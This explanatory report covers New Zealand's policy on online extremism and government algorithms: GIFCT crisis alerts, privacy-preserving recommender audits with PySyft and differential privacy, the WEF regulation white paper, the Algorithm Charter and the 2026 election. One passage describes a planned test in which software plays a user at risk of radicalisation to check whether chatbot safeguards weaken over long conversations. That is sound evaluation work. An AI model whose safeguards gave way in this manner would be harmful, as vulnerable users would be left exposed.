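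The clearest change after the Call was in crisis response. GIFCT treats its reaction to the Christchurch attack as the prototype of a procedure it first used formally in October 2019, when an attacker livestreamed an assault on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. Under this procedure, GIFCT alerts its members, passes on information and, if the attacker produced footage, lets members share hashes of it. GIFCT had used the procedure 35 times by the end of 2025, including 14 times that year.

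A September 2025 revision created three kinds of alert: for attacks with footage, for attackers with a large online presence but no footage, and for confused or unfolding situations. The first kind requires a formal decision by GIFCT's operating board, on which member companies sit. These figures count alerts and fingerprints, so they don't measure how many copies got through. Attackers have continued to livestream, including in Finland in May 2025 and near Moscow that December.

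Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, for a total of 39 members, while X (formerly Twitter), one of the founders, left to focus on its own safety work.

A 2020 OECD study, cited in Scoop's *OECD Joins Christchurch Call To Action*, found that only five of the world's 50 largest content-sharing services published transparency reports on terrorist and violent extremist content.

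### Questions for data that nobody outside could see

Progress on algorithms was slower. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* reports that several speakers at the Call's 2022 summit complained of a "lack of traction" on the algorithm commitments. Outsiders could not audit a recommender because they could not get the data. The companies had some good reasons for withholding it, since the records reveal what individual people watch, but they also had self-interested ones.

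The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which Ardern announced in September 2022, was an attempt to get round this. Its partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft. They paid OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software, to build a tool that other researchers could use to study radicalisation, rather than hiring investigators themselves. New Zealand contributed NZ$917,000, according to a Cabinet paper in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022). Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022) put the total cost at about US$1.5 million over nine months.

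Rawhiti-Connell pointed out in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* that Meta, Google and TikTok were absent from the announcement. Google and Facebook (now Meta) had supported the Call from the start, and the attacker had broadcast the mosque attack on Facebook. Without the three companies, the project could not study the recommendation algorithms that mattered most to the Call.

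OpenMined's software is called PySyft. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how it worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform:

1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it.
2. It gave the researchers mock data with the same structure, so that they could write and test their code.
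3. The researchers proposed a question, and sent the code along with an explanation of what it would do.
4. Dailymotion's staff reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the answer without ever seeing the data.

Even the answer to a query can reveal information about a person. If a researcher asks how many users saw a post, and then asks again with one user left out, the difference reveals whether that user saw it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to answers. It guarantees that, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's records and any set of possible answers, the probability of getting an answer in that set from one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability of getting one from the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's records changes those probabilities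 by a factor of at most about 1.105.

For a simple count, where one person changes the total by at most 1, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 in this example. An error of 10 hardly matters if 50,000 people saw something, but it is larger than the count itself if only eight did. The values of ε also add up over repeated questions, so a researcher with a total "privacy budget" of 1 can ask only ten questions at 0.1 each. Noise distorts small counts most, which is a problem for research on the Call's subject because extremist videos are likely to be a tiny share of what people watch.

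The dataset at LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, had about 70 million rows. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session, according to the OpenDP project, whose software added the noise. LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budgets.

Four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies before the first phase ended on 11 November 2023, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a UK government case study by OpenMined. Beers and Toner mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but the case study lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as companies where OpenMined installed the software. Twitter had originally offered to let outsiders replicate its research on algorithmic amplification.

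The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The researchers also looked at how LinkedIn distributed job advertisements across industries. None of the findings OpenMined lists is about terrorist or violent extremist content.

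The software test succeeded. OpenMined concluded that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside scrutiny, a strong conclusion given that it supplied the software and had tested it with only two willing customers. Beers and Toner were more cautious. Because the platform could refuse any question, they wanted laws requiring companies to accept important research. They also suggested that later versions should prevent companies from gaming an audit by deleting records or swapping in a different model. In a Cabinet paper, New Zealand officials admitted that they had found it "challenging" to study algorithms and people's paths to violence (DPMC, 2023). By 2025, participants still "would like" to build a global research network, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

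### Studying recommenders from the inside

Alistair Knott, who co-wrote the Otago report, had been working on the same problem with the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings together experts on AI policy. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and Pedreschi, 2021) proposed that outside experts work with the companies to study recommenders, using the companies' internal methods.

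Those methods are attractive because a platform can run experiments. It is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from users' own tastes using records of what they watched, because someone who sees many extremist videos may have gone looking for them. A company can assign users at random to two versions of its recommender and compare what they watch. With large enough groups, tastes will be about the same in both, so a consistent difference must come from the algorithm. Outsiders can't run these experiments without the company's help, and PySyft doesn't make them possible if it offers only past records. A later report from the project, the OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, found that there was still "very little public information" about what recommenders do to their users.

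It remains hard to say whether recommendation algorithms lead people to extremist material. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on auditing recommendations, cites earlier studies in which YouTube's recommendations could lead users to radical content, including creators who advocate white supremacy. Those studies show that this can happen, but not how many people it happens to or whether they would have found the material anyway. A New Zealand government inquiry found that online content had partly radicalised the Christchurch attacker, but *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* notes that he was also in contact with other far-right extremists, online and offline. The Call's cautious wording, "may drive users towards", still seems about right.

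### From government project to charity

In May 2024 Macron and New Zealand's new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, announced that a Christchurch Call Foundation would take over the work, with Ardern as its patron. It joined New Zealand's Charities Register on 27 May. New Zealand's government funding was to stop at the end of June, according to the NZ Herald, and the Foundation had pledges from philanthropists and members of the Call's community. Because that community includes the platforms, the move away from government may make the Call more dependent on them. In *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, Wolbers (2024) nevertheless welcomed the change, arguing that the government could have more influence on the companies' content policies by giving up its role.

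The Foundation has since turned towards safety tools and chatbots. It became a partner of ROOST around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord had founded ROOST as a non-profit to provide free, open-source safety software. ROOST focused first on child sexual abuse material, and the Foundation wanted similar tools for terrorist content. In September 2025 the Foundation's chief executive, Paul Ash, discussed how global coordination was becoming more complicated in the Lowy Institute's *How can we eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online?* (2025).

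In 2026 the Foundation was developing a test with Digital Public Square of how chatbots handle users at risk of radicalisation. Windeler and Rice describe the method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* Software plays a vulnerable user in a long conversation, because safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on. People and AI systems then score the chatbot's replies against a rubric, and experts on extremism check that the scenarios are realistic. Rice advises the Foundation, and the results were planned for release later in the year.

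The Foundation was also in talks about helping ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that directs chatbot users in crisis to helplines, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). ThroughLine wanted to offer people who show signs of extremism a specialised chatbot and a referral to human support. In April it was testing the technology but had not set a release date or decided whether the service would ever alert the authorities. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, worried about chatbots that end the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, because "that person might still be without support".

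## What did the World Economic Forum project produce, and was a regulator ever created?

New Zealand never created a regulator for government algorithms, but one official project, "Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI", considered the idea. New Zealand sponsored the project with the World Economic Forum. According to the AI Forum, a New Zealand association that promotes AI, a government fellow went to San Francisco in 2019 to join the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which the World Economic Forum runs. Alastair Farr, who led the Department of Internal Affairs' work on digital rights, wrote that the project aimed to produce a roadmap to help policymakers decide whether and how to regulate AI.

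The plan had four phases. The team would gather people and choose issues by the end of 2019, draft frameworks in the first half of 2020, test them in the second half, and encourage other governments to adopt them from January 2021. The team held a workshop in Wellington in October 2019 and another, with an international group, in San Francisco in January 2020. After COVID-19 arrived, the organisers cancelled the remaining workshops and used webinars to finish the World Economic Forum's *Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI* (2020), a white paper published that June. Its lead authors were Lofred Madzou and Michael Costigan of the Forum and Kate MacDonald, the New Zealand government's fellow.

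Participants disagreed about what "regulation" meant, so the team defined it very broadly, as the "formal and informal rules, norms and sanctions" that together shape people's behaviour towards a policy goal. This definition covers both awareness campaigns and fines. The team left out several related problems, including data protection, competition and the algorithmic amplification of online content, which the Christchurch Call had taken on. It thought these had different causes and would need different solutions.

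### Three products and a doubtful statistic

The white paper offers a plan for a national conversation, options for an oversight body, and guidelines for assessing government AI. The conversation was supposed to win social licence, meaning public acceptance that an organisation is trustworthy enough to do something risky. It has six steps, which organisers can repeat or skip:

1. **Discovery:** work out the issue and the goals, and ask whether AI suits the job at all.
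2. **Define:** settle the principles and values behind the discussion.
3. **Decide:** choose who takes part and how much their views will count.
4. **Design:** plan the events and any teaching material people will need.
5. **Analyse:** study the responses, adjust for vested interests and loud voices, and report back.
6. **Review:** ask participants how it went and, ideally, check whether it affected policy.

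Most of this is ordinary advice on consultation, but the third step is demanding because organisers have to admit in advance how much influence people will really have.

The twelve guidelines are for governments writing their own risk assessments. A project team should justify using AI, involve the people affected, and consult the law and other countries' frameworks. It should design the assessment around particular uses, apply it before launch and while the system runs, and explain how it ranks competing risks. It should also set measures of accuracy and fitness for purpose, specify the data, record who is accountable for the results, and define each person's role, including what could go wrong if they don't perform it properly. The last two guidelines encourage experiments and a shared library of past assessments. The guidelines overlap with the first steps of the Otago process, and the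 Forum team also wanted to start from PHRaE, the Ministry of Social Development's questionnaire. But the guidelines don't require an agency to get anyone's permission.

The team also wrote that existing legislation covered "some 80% of AI issues" in New Zealand. It gave no source for the figure and didn't explain what it had counted. Calculating such a percentage would require listing the issues, deciding whether a wrong parole score counts the same as a misdirected letter, and defining "covered".

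The 80% figure is best ignored, but the looser claim that existing law already covers a lot has better support. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) lists duties that apply to government systems. Agencies must be able to explain automated decisions, use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for, and keep records of how AI affected their work. They also need explicit legislation before automating a decision that a statute assigns to someone. But a law can apply to a problem without solving it, as the 2010 debt-collection complaint showed, and the Forum team expected existing law to be enough only in the short term.

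### A helper or a regulator?

The white paper is inconsistent about whether governments should create an AI regulator, the question that mattered most to the Otago researchers. Early on, the team reports that people wanted an independent group to advise users of AI. It adds that this group "should not be a regulatory body" but should have a "friendly face" and help people without monitoring them or enforcing anything. Six pages later, the team names two main options, a new regulatory body and a centre of excellence, and invites governments to try either or both.

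The centre of excellence would bring together staff from government, business, universities and civil society. It would advise agencies on building and buying algorithms, identify risks and share good practice. Its suggested functions also include collecting reports of errors and exposing problems as an ombudsman would, which is hard to do without monitoring anyone. Stats NZ's 2018 survey had already recommended a centre of excellence, as the Otago researchers noted at the time in Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government a great start*, although the project team describes the idea as one that emerged within the project.

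Participants in San Francisco had several objections to a new regulator. AI has so many uses that the regulator's scope would be hard to define. Treating all algorithms alike would ignore how much their risks differ. And overseeing a medical tool or a lending model takes specialist knowledge, which existing regulators may already have.

The World Economic Forum team answered some of this by saying that a regulator could call on outside experts and that its scope could depend on how people use a system. The team warned against defining that scope too narrowly, because the technology changes quickly, and pointed to the broad remits of the US Food and Drug Administration and New Zealand's proposed regulator of therapeutic products. It gave no separate answer on unequal risk.

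These objections are weaker against the Otago proposal than against a regulator for all AI. Gavaghan and colleagues wanted to regulate only the government's predictive algorithms, and they had considered a screening step that would exempt low-risk tools. Specialist knowledge would still be a problem, because a single office would need staff who understood both prisons and child protection.

The team also gets the Otago report wrong in the white paper. In support of specialist oversight, the team states that the report "recommends that individual bodies have oversight" of AI devices in particular contexts. Gavaghan and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite, one independent agency, as the team correctly states on the next page.

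The mistake is odd because four of the Otago report's five authors (Gavaghan, Maclaurin, Knott and Liddicoat) are listed as contributors to the white paper. The list doesn't show who wrote or checked which passage, so it is weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

### The pilots that did not happen

For New Zealand, the team planned to have a small working group of experts write an options paper on a new agency or a centre of excellence, and to try its guidelines on PHRaE. The project ended in July 2021. In response to an official-information request, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE, 2022) wrote in February 2022 that, because of the pandemic, the project had not reached the stage of developing a governance framework or consulting the public.

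The reply mentions no options paper and no trial of the guidelines, so the testing phase probably never took place in New Zealand. The ministry described the project mainly as a chance to learn from experts, and confirmed that the country had not signed up to any AI standards or commitments through the Forum. The therapeutic products regulator, which the white paper used as a local example of a regulator with a broad remit, was on hold.

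The project led to a series of blog posts, which the AI Forum hosted, on how governments can use AI responsibly and how to make sure AI systems comply with existing rules. The AI Forum was also drafting a national AI strategy with the government at the time, but New Zealand didn't get its first one until 2025, under a different government.

### The Algorithm Charter

Officials had nearly finished a charter when the Forum's white paper appeared. They had been working on it in response to the 2018 survey, and public consultation on a draft had closed on 31 December 2019, according to the government's data website (data.govt.nz, 2020). The white paper therefore had little influence on the charter.

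data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* dates from July 2020. Agencies that sign it make six kinds of commitment:

- explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions
- build a Māori perspective into their development and use
- consult the people they affect
- understand the data's limits and manage bias
- have algorithms regularly peer reviewed for unintended consequences
- keep human oversight, with a contact point and a way to challenge decisions

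GovTech Review's *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter* counted 21 signatories at the launch. The official list now has 29, including Corrections, the police, ACC and the Ministry of Social Development.

Signing is voluntary, and each agency decides which of its algorithms the commitments apply to. It rates an algorithm on a matrix by the likelihood of an unintended harm and the severity of the impact. The higher the risk, the stronger the case for applying the Charter. A briefing in the official papers released on data.govt.nz describes this choice as a compromise. Some members of the public feared that a narrow definition would let agencies neglect tools that fell outside it, while many agencies feared the cost of a broad one.

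The matrix leaves a lot to judgement. In the invented example of a fraud model that wrongly flags 495 honest claimants, one official might rate the impact low because they expect a flag to cause a short delay, while another might rate it high because they expect it to leave claimants without income for weeks. Whether the Charter applied to the model could then depend on who filled in the form.

The Charter improves on the Otago recommendation in one respect. It does not define "algorithm" technically, on the ground that a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. It could therefore cover a paper checklist like YORST, the police form for young offenders, which a regulator of "predictive algorithms" might have had to exclude.

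The consultancy Taylor Fry assessed the charter's first year in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). It interviewed 25 agencies and experts and found almost universal support for the charter. Agencies had listed their algorithms and rated the risks, and some had chosen simpler models so that staff could oversee them properly. The Ministry of Justice had published a list with the purpose and risk rating of each algorithm. Few agencies had yet applied the commitments to particular algorithms, and some could not measure bias.

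Several of the reviewers' findings support the Otago case for outside oversight. Some agencies thought the matrix was too easy to "game", and some believed that another agency had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm. One heavy user of algorithms had not signed the Charter because it feared the cost of complying. Experts said that people had very little chance of individual recourse over decisions informed by an algorithm. The reviewers suggested considering an oversight body and an annual public register, and passed on a proposal for non-binding audits. Their terms of reference excluded the Charter's voluntary status, but the reviewers touched on it.

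Progress on these suggestions has been patchy. Officials released a toolkit for assessing the impact of algorithms in December 2023, and agencies have a group for sharing experience. But *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* reports that, two years later, no agency had published a completed assessment. A search of the signatories' websites in December 2025 found only one agency-wide list, the Ministry of Justice's. Canada requires its federal agencies to publish their assessments, which suggests that publication is feasible.

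Compared with the regulator that Gavaghan and colleagues proposed, the Charter looks like this:

| Function | Otago proposal | Algorithm Charter | Later additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | The regulator keeps one | None | Officials have promised a central one by 2027 |
| Check before use | The regulator considers a report from the agency | The agency rates its own risk | A toolkit for impact assessments |
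| Power to refuse | Yes, and power to impose conditions | None | None |
| Annual report | The regulator lists each algorithm's inputs and outputs | None, though agencies promise to explain their own algorithms | Government surveys of AI use |

The promised register may fall short of what the Otago team wanted. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* describes a central hub, not necessarily open to the public, where agencies can share registries, standards and tools. The same official's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* recorded 272 uses at 70 agencies in 2025. A survey can show how quickly AI is spreading through government, but people contesting a decision need to know which system the agency used on them.

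### Light-touch policy and the 2026 election

After 2023 the government concentrated on getting agencies and businesses to use more AI. In July 2024 the technology minister, Judith Collins, published a Cabinet paper promising a "light-touch, proportionate, and risk-based approach". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the government would rely on existing laws and add new rules only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks". By February 2025, according to a ministerial statement on Scoop, the Government Chief Digital Officer had released an overarching framework for public servants on using all forms of AI safely, in addition to separate guidance on generative AI.

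The national strategy followed in July 2025. It aimed to make New Zealand good at adopting AI that others had built, and the minister responsible, Shane Reti, estimated that AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038. TheLawyerMag's *New Zealand's first AI strategy announced* reported that the government planned to manage the risks with existing privacy, consumer and human rights law, and had no apparent plans for AI legislation. MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discloses that the ministry used AI for some of the "content ideation", and adds that it had signed the Algorithm Charter.

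Reforms announced in 2026 would increase the government's use of AI while cutting the core public service to about 55,000 people by 2029, according to Digital Watch's *New Zealand outlines public service reforms focused on digital systems and AI*. If fewer staff use AI to help make more decisions, the Otago team's worry about complacent human reviewers becomes more pressing.

Whether to set up an AI office became an issue in the general election of 7 November 2026. The governing National Party opposed one and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). Its coalition partner ACT wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas.

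The New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) promised an Office of AI and clear standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect others' lives. The plan's regulator was for online safety, and the AI office would coordinate work across government, much like the Forum's centre of excellence. The plan was therefore less like the Otago proposal than the headline of RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) suggests.

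The Greens came closer to proposing a regulator. According to News Wire, their plan included public registers of the AI systems agencies use, audits of high-risk algorithms, a right to challenge or opt out of AI-assisted decisions, and an AI office that would grow into an independent commission.

Neither side won a majority. After the final count on 27 November, the National-led coalition needed the support of the centrist Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Christopher Luxon stayed on as caretaker prime minister, and Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reported that another election was possible. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. At the beginning of December, the parties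 were still negotiating and the light-touch strategy was still in place.
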